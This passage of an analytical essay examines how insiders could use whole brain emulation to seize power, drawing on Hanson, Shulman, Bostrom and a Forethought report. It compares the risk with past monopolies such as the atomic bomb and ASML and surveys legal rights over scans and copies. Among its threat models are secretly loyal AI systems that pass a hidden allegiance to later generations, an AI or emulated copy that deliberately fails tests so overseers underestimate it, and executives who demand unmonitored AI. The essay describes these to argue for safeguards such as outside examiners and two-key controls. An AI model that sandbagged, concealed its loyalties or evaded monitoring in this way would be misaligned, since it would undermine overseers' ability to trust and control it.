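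The copies might also turn on one another. Hanson thought some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly. If Viktor wants to rule in person, four copies of him would compete for one position. Shulman offers a partial solution. Someone who cares equally about all their future copies has a reason to make those copies care about one another, and Viktor could try to train himself into that attitude before the scan. An insider who wanted a cause to win, and didn't mind who led it, would have less need for this training.

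### Bostrom's upload that improves itself

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes a scenario in which the first copy has a much larger advantage. Emulation, or "uploading", arrives before human-level AI, and someone enhances an emulated mind by running it faster, adding computing resources or streamlining its design. Beyond some point, the mind can work out further improvements for itself, and each smarter version is better at designing the next.

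If one insider's emulation suddenly becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at about the human level, it could rapidly invent new technologies and, if it chose, prevent anyone else from uploading. The future might then reflect the preferences of one selfish person. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "shriek", because it achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

The self-improvement is the hardest part to believe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to change one part without disturbing others. Salamon thinks trial and error could still find improvements, as evolution did. But scientists can't yet reliably make a person more trusting, and making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger change.

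A takeover might not require self-improvement. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that copying and speed could turn a single emulation into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Salamon says copies of one person could take over economically or by hacking. Shulman argues that copies with the same stable values would make it easier than expected for a single power to dominate the world.

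All of these routes depend on cheap computing. Salamon imagines a project that has a four-year lead, like the American lead in building the atomic bomb, and runs its copies a thousand times faster than people. The project would have four thousand years of thinking time before its rivals caught up. At one to three times human speed, it would have four to twelve years.

The importance of self-improvement in Bostrom's scenario depends on how many chips each copy needs. If a copy needs 20,000 chips, the scenario relies heavily on self-improvement, because without it Viktor's hidden copies are only a few capable engineers with privileged access. Viktor can do without self-improvement if each copy needs only one chip.

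The copies could also build an AI that improves itself, since software designed by people should be easier to redesign than a brain. Bostrom warns separately that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals. But if advanced AI comes before emulation, as most people who follow both fields expect, insiders at AI companies will have that opportunity without anyone undergoing a fatal brain scan.

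Hanson doubted that emulated people would seize power by force. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but they don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next victims. This argument is more reassuring about a large, mixed population of emulations living among humans than about a few secret copies of one man. Hanson thought violence was more likely between groups that live apart.

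### An undisclosed copy and devoted successors

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups identifies two dangers that have close equivalents here. One is exclusive access, where only a few people can use certain capabilities. For example, a chief executive might demand an unmonitored version of the company's best AI, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risks.

The equivalent in an emulation project is an undisclosed first copy. It would be much less powerful than the millions of superhuman AI systems that worry Forethought. Its main advantage would be that it could act before regulators had written any rules and while rivals still thought the method didn't work.

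The copy could also help hide that the emulation had worked. Forethought warns that a leader might tell a secretly loyal AI to do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Viktor's copy would already understand the plan. It could slur its words and fail the memory tests, and the project would record another failed emulation. Few people would be suspicious, because most would expect the first attempts to fail.

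The other danger is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but really serves one person or group. In Forethought's example, a chief executive orders obedient AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation passes it on, until secretly loyal systems control military equipment.

No one knows how to write loyalty into a brain, so a leader would have to find templates who were already devoted, such as a sibling or a former bodyguard. Auditors can search an AI's training data and code for signs of tampering, but a devoted person's scan would contain none. They would do better to investigate the template's past, including former employers, debts and friendships. Once a few devoted copies were in place, the leader could put them in charge of screening later templates.

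A leader might need only one devoted template, because not every copy would have to be devoted. Davidson told AXRP that a loyal tenth can carry out a coup while the rest stay passive. If so, the 20 copies of the police planner in the imagined interior ministry might be enough.

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that selection among emulations would produce this kind of devotion. He accepts that it would favour people who peacefully agree to a copy's terms, but thinks this would fall well short of loyalty to a larger group. His doubt matters less if a leader personally picks a few templates, although the leader could still misjudge them.

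### What could go wrong for the insider

An insider who emulates himself has to die before his copy can take power. Philosophers disagree about whether anything but a biological brain can be conscious, and if nothing else can, he will never experience the power he arranged for his copy. A healthy, ambitious insider therefore has good reason to let someone else go first, while a dying chief executive has much less to lose and may be the most likely to try.

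The copy might also be too impaired to plan anything. Hanson expected that most models that fell slightly short would go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because they mishandled the hormones that regulate emotion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that the result could be "effectively drunk or insane". Or the emulation might be generic, without Viktor's memories, passwords or ambitions.

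If the scan recorded everything needed and an early emulation failed only because of the software, the project could fix the software and start again from the same file. But Viktor would have to rely on his allies to keep the file and stay interested, perhaps for years.

Even a perfect copy might have no right to Viktor's job or money. When Hanson imagined an emulated lawyer copying herself, he assumed that the original would keep her job, spouse and unique possessions while the copy started from scratch. A scan that killed Viktor would be worse for the copy, because his shares would go to his heirs and the board would appoint his successor. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* notes that the law might not treat an emulation as a person at all.

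The copy would remember Viktor's passwords, which would work until someone closed his accounts. To keep them open, it might pretend that he was alive and working from home, using AI-generated video for meetings. This could last weeks, but probably not the years it might take to gain control of the project, because someone would eventually want to see him in person.

### The leader who stays alive

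A chief executive could avoid most of these problems by staying alive and having Viktor scanned instead. The chief executive keeps the job, the shares and the legal authority to sign contracts, while Viktor's copy does the secret work. If the copy is impaired, the chief executive can have someone else scanned.

Suppose each scan has a one in five chance of producing a competent copy. The leader would need five attempts on average, or five years at one scan a year, and four of the people scanned would have died without producing a competent copy. An insider who went first would have an 80% chance of being one of the failures. A leader who waited could still be scanned years later, once the method had proved safe.

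This version is also easier to disguise, because no one would have to switch labels or hide a death. The board would see a terminally ill employee who had volunteered for a scan, with all the required signatures, and a chief executive who supported the decision.

But the leader would have to decide how far to trust the copy. If Viktor's copy controls its own computers, it can lock the leader out. If the leader keeps the power to switch it off, the copy has to ask for more chips and passwords, and other administrators have more chances to notice. Forethought's fictional project leader, Nathan Reeves, avoids this dilemma because his AI systems answer only to him, whereas a human subordinate may start to wonder why the leader is still in charge.

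Even so, a living leader with a scanned subordinate seems the more likely route to power, because the leader can survive a failed scan.

### Staff who volunteer because nobody else will

The first person scanned may not be seeking power. Animal tests can't show whether a person's memories and personality will survive, so someone has to be the first to take that risk. Staff would understand the risk better than anyone, and some might think it wrong to ask a stranger to take it.

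Some proposals would deliberately make insiders the first people to be emulated. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by a researcher known as davidad, who thought that human uploads might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding. The hope is to emulate people who work on AI safety so that they can think faster. One participant in the discussion estimated a chance of about 70% that proteins in neurons' membranes would be a major obstacle, so the first volunteers would be taking a serious risk.

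The danger remains even if Viktor volunteers honestly. His copy will be the best person to find faults in the emulation software, since it can report from the inside that colours look wrong or that yesterday is hard to remember, and it will also know how to fix the code. His colleagues might give it access to its own machines to save time, thereby taking the same step as the conspirators. Forethought suggests that leaders may think about seizing power only once a clear opportunity appears, and the same could be true of an honest volunteer.

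Volunteers from outside the project would be safer in this respect because they wouldn't know its passwords. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) argues that doctors should develop brain preservation into a reliable procedure for terminal patients, with scanning and emulation to follow if science allows. Hanson thought that many of the first emulations might come from people whose bodies had been frozen after death, if it was easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. But dying patients might be desperate enough to accept risks they didn't understand, so they would need independent advice.

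### Precautions for the first scans

Forethought recommends that AI companies build security that holds even against their own senior executives. For an emulation project, that would mean at least the following:

- **Public notice of every first scan.** Before it scans a new person, the project should publish the date, the reason and the names of those who approved the scan. An independent registrar should confirm the template's identity and keep a DNA sample to compare with the tissue, which would expose switched labels. The project should give notice again when it starts the first copy.
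- **Separation of scanning from system administration.** Nobody who chooses templates or handles tissue should be able to start copies or assign chips. The project should cancel a template's passwords before the scan, and no copy should have administrator rights over its own computers. If a copy finds a fault in the software, living engineers should make the repair.
- **A rule against favourites.** Leaders shouldn't approve scans of their relatives, personal staff or close associates. The first few templates should come from outside the project's management.
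- **Outside testing.** Examiners who don't report to the project's leaders should be able to question the first copy and see all the records of its computing time. They should treat a failed test as a possible deception, and compare the results with recordings of the copy's simulated brain activity.
- **Two keys for every copy.** Starting a copy should require approval from people at two separate institutions, and the logs should go to a machine that neither can edit alone.

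Each rule has a drawback. Public notice would expose volunteers and their families to unwanted attention, so the registrar might have to withhold some names. Denying copies access to their own software would slow repairs, which could prolong the suffering of an impaired copy. The project should let such a copy ask an outside examiner to pause it.

A determined leader might also abolish the rules. Forethought concedes this but expects some safeguards to survive because no single person can remove them. A registrar and a second key-holder outside the company would be harder to dismiss than an internal ethics committee. Hanson thought covert uploading might happen even under a world government. But a secret project would need thousands of microscopes and, until robots took over the work, more than a thousand workers who might reveal it.

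The rules would have to be in place early. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a project with very advanced AI to help could scan a human brain in two to four months once its mouse tests had succeeded. Few legislatures could agree on a registrar that quickly, so legislatures would need to appoint one before anyone had emulated a mouse.

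## A sole emulation project compared with past technological monopolies

The first project to emulate a human would, for a time, be a sole project, meaning the only organisation able to make and run human emulations. Its power would depend on how long that lasted and how much it could grow in the meantime.

### How a lead could grow

Copies could earn money or do research, and the project would use the proceeds to buy computers to run more copies. Hanson expected the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, as long as someone lent the money.

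At today's estimates, a full emulation of Ana would cost far more than she could earn, so only one-chip imitations could pay for their own growth. Each would cost $2 an hour to run and earn an engineer's $200, leaving a profit of $198. If a chip and its share of a data centre cost $50,000, an imitation working day and night would earn enough for another in 253 hours. Their number would double in about a week if every new imitation went straight to work. If competition cut their pay to $20 an hour, doubling would take about 80 days.

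Economic growth after emulation is forecast to be similarly fast. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Shulman, citing Hanson's work, writes that economies might double every few weeks or less. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes recalls Hanson forecasting at an Oxford conference that the economy would double "every couple of weeks". Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow such growth.

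A project couldn't keep doubling every week by buying chips. If it started with a million chips and doubled weekly, it would own the whole present world stock in less than six weeks. That stock has recently been doubling about every nine months. To grow faster than that for long, the copies would have to get chip factories and power stations built faster, which takes physical work. Doubling times of weeks are therefore more plausible for a later economy full of robots than for a sole project's first year.

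### A year's head start

Suppose two projects are identical except that one starts a year before the other. If both grow at the same steady rate, the leader's size relative to the follower's is:

2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage when the follower starts |
|---|---|
| One month | 4,096 to 1 |
| Three months | 16 to 1 |
| Nine months | 2.5 to 1 |
| Two years | 1.4 to 1 |

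If one project starts a year before another, each begins with 200 copies, and the number of copies doubles every two years, the leader has 283 copies when the follower starts. A slightly larger budget could cancel that advantage. If the number doubles every month, the leader has 819,200. A year's head start gives a tenfold advantage only if the doubling time is less than about 3.6 months.

Full emulations couldn't double every month for a year on hardware close to today's. At 20,000 chips each, 819,200 copies would need 16 billion chips, almost 400 times the world's stock. The same number of imitations that run on one chip each would need about 2% of that stock.

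The leader's advantage starts to shrink when it can't get more chips. Suppose neither project can get more than 4 million, and each runs imitations that need one chip apiece and double in number every month. The leader reaches its limit after 14 months and the follower after 26. The leader outnumbers the follower by more than ten to one until about month 23, so it has nearly two years to make its position permanent, perhaps by taking over the chip supply or getting the government to outlaw rivals. A leader that expected the follower to catch up would have a strong reason to act early.

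Even a 4,096-to-1 lead in emulated analysts might not decide a conflict, because a country with nuclear weapons could still deter a rival with that lead.

### Whether one group could dominate the world

Shulman thinks that fast growth could overcome even this. If one country allowed copies that accept deletion and others banned them, that country could soon have far more economic and military power than the rest. With a large enough lead, it might disarm them. The other countries would see this coming and might drop their bans.

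Shulman points out that an army and police force copied from one saved emulation could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship, depending on who controlled them.

Such an army might also take risks that no human army would. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but copies who saw deletion as routine would expect the survivors to replace the dead, using captured hardware. The example only works if almost everyone in the country is such a copy. A human ruler with a few million copies would still have a human population and might die in the retaliation. The retaliation could also destroy the factories needed to replace the copies' hardware.

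In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that shared values might at most make cooperating groups somewhat larger than they are now, but wouldn't produce a single worldwide group. If he is also right that groups can act together without shared values, an alliance of ordinary countries might coordinate well enough to resist.

In 1994, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the risks of sudden change. Soldiers with backups needn't fear death, but he regarded this as one more form of cheap labour. Having such soldiers doesn't determine whether attack is easier than defence, or how quickly a country can arm.

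Hanson's doubts seem justified for a world with many competing groups of copies. They are less reassuring about a sole project, which would have no competitors at first. Past monopolies on important technologies are better evidence of what a sole supplier can do.

### The American atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. It controlled the designs and the factories that made the explosive material. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, also secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium, mainly from the Belgian Congo. Prospectors later found that uranium is fairly common. Most people had thought it was rare, but few had ever had a reason to look for it. The shortage of known ore slowed the Soviet project but did not stop it.

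American leaders hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more cooperative. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes how little the armed forces could have done to carry out such a threat. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had 22 bombers that could carry atomic weapons. A war plan from that year called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and assumed a stock of at least 100, but by June 1948 the United States had only about 50. A civilian agency held the bombs and told the planners very little. Crews had outdated information about their targets, and some would have had to fly one-way missions.

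That same month, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly, and President Truman responded by flying in food and coal. Truman also kept military spending low, partly out of fear that rearming would provoke the Soviets into war.

The Soviet Union ended the monopoly by building its own bomb. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin argued that published information helped the Soviets more than most people think. The US government released an official history of the project in August 1945, before the war ended. It left out anything that a well-equipped laboratory would need more than a year or two to work out, but Soviet engineers still learned from it what kinds of plant to build. Spies supplied about 1,000 useful pages, which contained the crucial fact that a plutonium bomb needs a different design from the simplest uranium one. Above all, the bombing of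 Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could be built.

Almost everyone in the United States expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves's estimates ranged from 5 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that the Soviet Union would need another five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Groves correctly saw that the Soviet Union was short of uranium and industry, but he underestimated how much Stalin could force an impoverished population to sacrifice. People also kept repeating "five years", often without saying whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stock of usable weapons. Forecasts about a rival's first emulation could go wrong in the same way, since "an emulation" might mean a generic brain that can talk or 200 copies of a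 grid engineer.

The United States kept its lead after the Soviet test. It had about 200 warheads in 1949, according to American Scientist, and by 1950 it had roughly 300 to the Soviet Union's five. Even so, it did not try to disarm the Soviet Union by force.

### British telegraph cables

British dominance of undersea telegraph cables lasted much longer. The first lasting transatlantic cable opened in 1866, and British companies ran most of the world's network for decades afterwards. They owned about two-thirds of its length in 1892 and about half in 1923. Britain also had most of the ships that could lay and repair cables, and its merchants dominated the trade in gutta-percha, a South-East Asian tree latex that was the best underwater insulation available.

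Because so many messages passed through British stations, the government could read them, delay them or stop them. During the Boer War, which began in 1899, censors in Aden controlled telegrams to southern Africa. In August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. The Germans then had to rely on radio and other countries' cables. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Germany had sent it over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain. To hide that they had been reading American traffic, the British obtained another copy in Mexico before showing Washington the message, which helped bring the United States into the war.

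Openly using this power risked alienating the foreign customers the cable companies needed and the foreign governments that had to let them bring their cables ashore. Censorship during the Boer War gave France and Germany a strong reason to pay for their own lines. A British company made Germany's first Atlantic cable in 1900, but a German company made the second, which opened in 1904.

Radio weakened Britain's dominance in cables more than rival cables did. From 1926 the Marconi company's shortwave stations linked Britain with Canada, Australia and other distant countries at much lower cost, and they needed neither gutta-percha nor cable ships. They took so much business from the cables that the main British cable and radio companies merged in 1929. A British firm also led in radio, but other countries could build their own transmitters without needing permission to land a cable.

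### ASML and the most advanced chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that each machine costs about $250 million. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second to create a plasma that gives off ultraviolet light, and the machine focuses this light with mirrors that take months to make. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

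This monopoly gives governments a say over who can make the best chips. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. People involved in China's chip programme told Reuters that export controls had restricted Huawei's production of advanced chips. ASML itself has much less freedom to use this power. It needs export licences, it relies on the German company Zeiss for mirrors, and most of its income comes from a few chipmakers that it can't risk offending.

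China has tried to catch up by hiring people who know how the machines work. In early 2025 a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. It had not made any by August 2026, when James reviewed China's plans in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

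A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled its own EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while commercial machines need several hundred. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable lithography machine within a decade. One thinks the publicity is partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are futile.

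Progress on older machines has been faster. In the summer of 2026, China began producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which print less advanced chips (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). James puts output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A smuggled EUV chipmaking machine could help Chinese engineers more than another prototype would. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that US officials had told ASML that one of its most advanced machines might have reached China. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML denies ever shipping one there. One machine would be useful to take apart, but it couldn't supply a whole chip industry.

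ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. At that pace, China would produce commercial chips in 2043. It will probably be quicker, because it can hire people who have already solved many of the problems and buy second-hand parts from older ASML machines. The Soviet bomb project also shows that a determined state can move quickly. But the comparison is limited, because chipmaking machines have to run reliably for years, unlike a handful of bombs that only need to work once.

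### AT&T's patents

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents of 1876 and 1877 gave his company a legal monopoly in the United States. After they expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they ran almost half of the country's telephones. AT&T, by then the parent company of the Bell telephone system, responded by buying rivals and refusing to connect many others to its long-distance lines. It also bought patents. In 1913 it bought rights to the vacuum tube, which made coast-to-coast calls possible. Its research arm, Bell Labs, later produced many inventions of its own, such as the transistor.

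By the mid-1950s, the Bell system owned most local telephone equipment and nearly all long-distance lines. This gave it detailed control over how people used the telephone. It even banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, until a court overturned the ban in 1956. But regulators limited what Bell could charge, and it depended on roughly 700,000 employees.

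The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, hoping to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment maker. But Western Electric also produced military systems and ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Defense Department pressed for a mild settlement. The settlement, a consent decree of January 1956, let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service.

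The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree increased inventions building on those patents by 17% in the first five years. None of the increase came from the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T still bought most of what it used from Western Electric. AT&T could no longer use the patents to shut out competitors, but its telephone monopoly survived until the government broke up the company in 1984. A sole project might likewise keep its monopoly after being ordered to license its neuron model if it also owned the computers and the only good scans.

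### The four monopolies side by side

| | Atomic bomb | Telegraph cables | EUV lithography | AT&T's patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader controlled | Designs, factories, known uranium | Most cables, repair ships and insulation | The only commercial machines | Telephone inventions, backed by the main network |
| How long it lasted | 4 years | About 60 years | 7 years of commercial chips so far | About 17 years, then from about 1913 to 1956 |
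| Power it gave | Threats that rarely worked | Reading and blocking messages | Denying rivals the best chips | Deciding who could use inventions and connect devices |
| Main limits | Few bombs and aircraft, fear of war | Foreign customers and landing rights | Suppliers, customers and export law | Regulators and antitrust law |
| What ended it | A rival's bomb | Rival cables, then radio | Still in place | Expiry, then compulsory licensing |

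These four cases can't show how long a technological monopoly usually lasts or how often its owner abuses it. They are famous examples, and people rarely write histories of short-lived leads. The cases also differ too much for an average to mean anything, and adding one more could change the impression entirely. The Byzantine Empire, for example, guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so well that historians still don't know it. The cases are more useful for finding out what made each monopoly strong or weak, and whether emulation would have the same features.

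### How emulation would differ

A sole emulation project could use copies of an emulation researcher to improve its own technology, whereas atomic bombs couldn't help design better bombs. AT&T is the closest precedent, because its telephone income paid for research that produced new patents. Two hundred copies of a leading researcher, working around the clock at their best, could do more than the few hundred people now in the field. But they would share the same blind spots and would still have to wait months for laboratory-grown neurons to mature. AI researchers might do much of the same work for far less money.

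Knowing that emulation works might not let rivals go much faster than the leader did. Gordin notes that no country has built an atomic bomb faster than the United States did, even though all the later ones knew it could be done. A rival that started from nothing might therefore need many years, but one that was already scanning mouse brains might need only a few. Stolen software could reduce the time either would need.

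The leader would need fewer people to use its technology than the other monopolists did. The American bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, while a brain scan might take one or two thousand. After the scan, the operator would mainly need data-centre staff and a power supply. China learned how to build its prototype from engineers who had left ASML, but the leader's best engineers might be copies, who couldn't leave to work for a rival.

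Outsiders would also find it hard to see what the copies were doing. American aircraft detected the Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific, but no aircraft could detect that copies had drafted a decree or planned arrests. Britain's telegraph cables are a better comparison, because cutting a cable was obvious but reading messages wasn't. France and Germany could respond to open censorship by building their own lines. A sole project that worked quietly might not give other countries that warning.

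### AI as a rival product

A sole project would have much less power if customers could get the same work done by AI. Hanson (1994) assumed that emulation would come first, and expected the age of emulations to end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost. If AI arrives first, an emulation project might never have a monopoly on artificial skilled labour.

Cheap AI would also limit what the project could charge, because a power company wouldn't pay for Ana unless she did something an AI system couldn't. Several companies sell AI systems, so the power company could switch if one of them refused to serve it. A government threatened by an army of emulated planners could use its own AI planners. The growth of the project's lead would matter much less, because its copies would compete with a larger and cheaper workforce from the start.

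Radio broke Britain's cable monopoly because it needed almost nothing that Britain controlled. AI would let customers do without the scans and the neuron model, but it runs on the same chips as emulations, so a company that controlled most of the world's chips could restrict both. AI would also do little to weaken the emulation project if the company running it was also a leading AI supplier, or if the power that company sought depended on emulating a particular person, such as a general whose officers would obey only a voice they knew.

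A ban on advanced AI could restore the monopoly if it exempted emulations and they became cheap. Other countries would then have to choose between renting the project's copies, building their own and lifting the ban.

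## Legal rights over scans and running copies

AT&T could use its patents to shut out rivals only because courts enforced them, and the 1956 settlement took that power away. Law could strengthen or weaken an emulation operator in the same way. No court has ruled on an emulation, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases about cells, corpses, data and software. Legal rights would differ for the preserved brain, the scan, the emulation software and the running copy.

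### The preserved brain

In 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed the spleen of John Moore, who had leukaemia. His doctor developed a valuable cell line from it without telling him, and the university patented the line. In Moore v. Regents (1990), California's supreme court ruled that Moore could not sue as the owner of the cells, but could sue the doctor for hiding a financial interest. On this reasoning, Ana has a right to an honest explanation before her scan, but the scanning plant keeps the slices of her brain and anything it earns from them.

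Her family might not be able to get the tissue back either. Orville Richardson of Iowa had agreed to let Alcor, a company that freezes the dead, preserve his head, but his brother and sister buried him instead. In 2010 a state appeals court ordered them to let Alcor dig him up, because relatives can't cancel a person's gift of their own body. Tissue law therefore favours whoever holds a signed consent form.

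### The scan

The European Union's data protection regulation covers only living people, although member states can add rules for the dead. Since scanning kills the template, Ana would lose the regulation's protection before the file was complete. Her copy could claim the scan as her own personal data, but only if the law accepted that the copy was a living person.

American copyright law gives a scan little protection because it requires some originality, and a microscope's record of synapses has almost none. The operator could instead rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its holder keeps it secret, but this would give the operator a reason not to disclose what it has.

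Frozen embryos may be a closer comparison, since a scan can also become someone if another person decides to start it. In Davis v. Davis (1992), Tennessee's supreme court ruled on a divorced couple's dispute over their frozen embryos. It held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and that the partner who did not want to become a parent should ordinarily win. A similar rule for scans would let a template who refused to be copied stop an operator from running copies. But Ana would have to put her refusal in writing before she died, and someone would have to enforce it.

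States have treated potential people inconsistently. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah recognise embryos as people but deny personhood to AI, which some expect to develop human characteristics.

### Neural data laws

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset that records brain signals and sued its American maker, Emotiv, for keeping his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered the company to delete them and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

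Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but both define it as information from measuring the *activity* of a person's nervous system. A scan records the structure of a dead brain, so it probably falls outside both definitions. Colorado also protects data about the body's properties and composition, but only if someone uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify people. An operator who wants Ana's skills already knows who she is, so they would not need her scan to identify her.

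The definitions fit a running copy better, because the operator can record every simulated neuron as it fires. But these laws protect consumers, meaning human residents of the state, so a copy would first have to prove that she was one.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and warns against using brain data to monitor workers' productivity. If a country applied these protections to copies, an operator could not freely read Ana's brain for signs of disloyalty. But the recommendation isn't binding, and it was written for devices worn by living people.

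### The software and the running copy

Copyright clearly protects the emulation software, which favours the developer. American courts can order the destruction of unlicensed copies of a program. If Ana escaped to a friendly university that had no licence for the neuron model, the developer could ask a judge to order the destruction of the software she runs on.

A judge could refuse for Ana's sake only if she counts as a person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, think an emulated individual might have a claim to human rights, and want legal standards to include a minimum set of tests of how closely a model matches the original. Such tests would help courts, but they would also give operators a reason to keep their models just below the pass mark. The version of Ana that could replace a whole workforce, a one-chip imitation,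 would probably fail the tests and so have no rights.

By June 2026, at least nine US state legislatures had passed or considered laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee did so in April 2026. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for such a bill, but the bill seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes the state as having almost no AI rules.

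The legislators had chatbots in mind, but some of their wording would cover Ana:

- **Tennessee.** "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A copy is a software program even if a court accepts that her intelligence isn't artificial. The original draft, quoted in LegiList's *SB 837*, would also have excluded her, because it defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*.
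- **Ohio.** The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods, which describes an emulation very well. The bill was still in committee according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.
- **Idaho.** The law names artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. Ana's lawyer could argue that she is a natural intelligence, but a judge might still class the computer as an inanimate object.

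Ohio's bill would give anything Ana earned to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating her. But it would also restrict the operator, because a copy could not legally serve as a company's director or manager, and the owner or user would be responsible for any harm she did. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal that would likewise stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges. A state has good reason to prevent that by law, but it could do so without declaring that no software will ever be a person.

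None of the laws and bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests making legislators renew them after ten years, or review them if a scientific body reports a major change in what is known. That seems sensible for emulation, which may arrive decades after the people who wrote the legal definitions have left office.

Some opponents of AI personhood rely on arguments that apply less well to emulations. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that a natural person needs a unified consciousness that lasts over time, and that today's AI systems are unlikely to have one. A faithful copy of Ana who ran for years might have one. An operator who reset her every evening could argue that she didn't last long enough to qualify, so a court that accepted this test should ignore interruptions the operator had caused.

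A company-like legal status would be easier to grant but might help the operator more than Ana. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a kind of company run entirely by an AI agent. If each copy had a company of her own, the operator could spread risky work among hundreds of these companies and let any that lost a lawsuit go bankrupt. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper that warns of this problem with AI entities. Minimum capital rules for each entity become ineffective when owners can create entities for almost nothing, and one defect in a shared model can cause harm through all of them at once.

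### What the proposed rights would take from an operator

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that emulated people should have strict privacy and should either own the hardware they run on or have it legally protected, since it is in a sense their body. He also thought they might have a right to contact with the world outside their simulation, and to run fast enough to take part in it. Gizmodo lists seven rights that its writer George Dvorsky suggested in 2010, including rights to refuse copying, experiments, shutdown and changes to one's code.

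| Right | What the operator would lose | How it might get round the right |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to copying | Free choice of how many copies to start | Find one copy who agrees, then copy her |
| Protection from deletion | Resets that erase a refusal | Store her and never restart her |
| Protection from alteration | Edits and simulated drugs | Change what she believes instead |
| Computing time | The threat of switching her off | Run her for an hour a year |
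| Contact with the outside | Control over what she knows | Forge the replies |
| Privacy of thought | Lie detectors and loyalty tests | Call the monitoring a safety measure |

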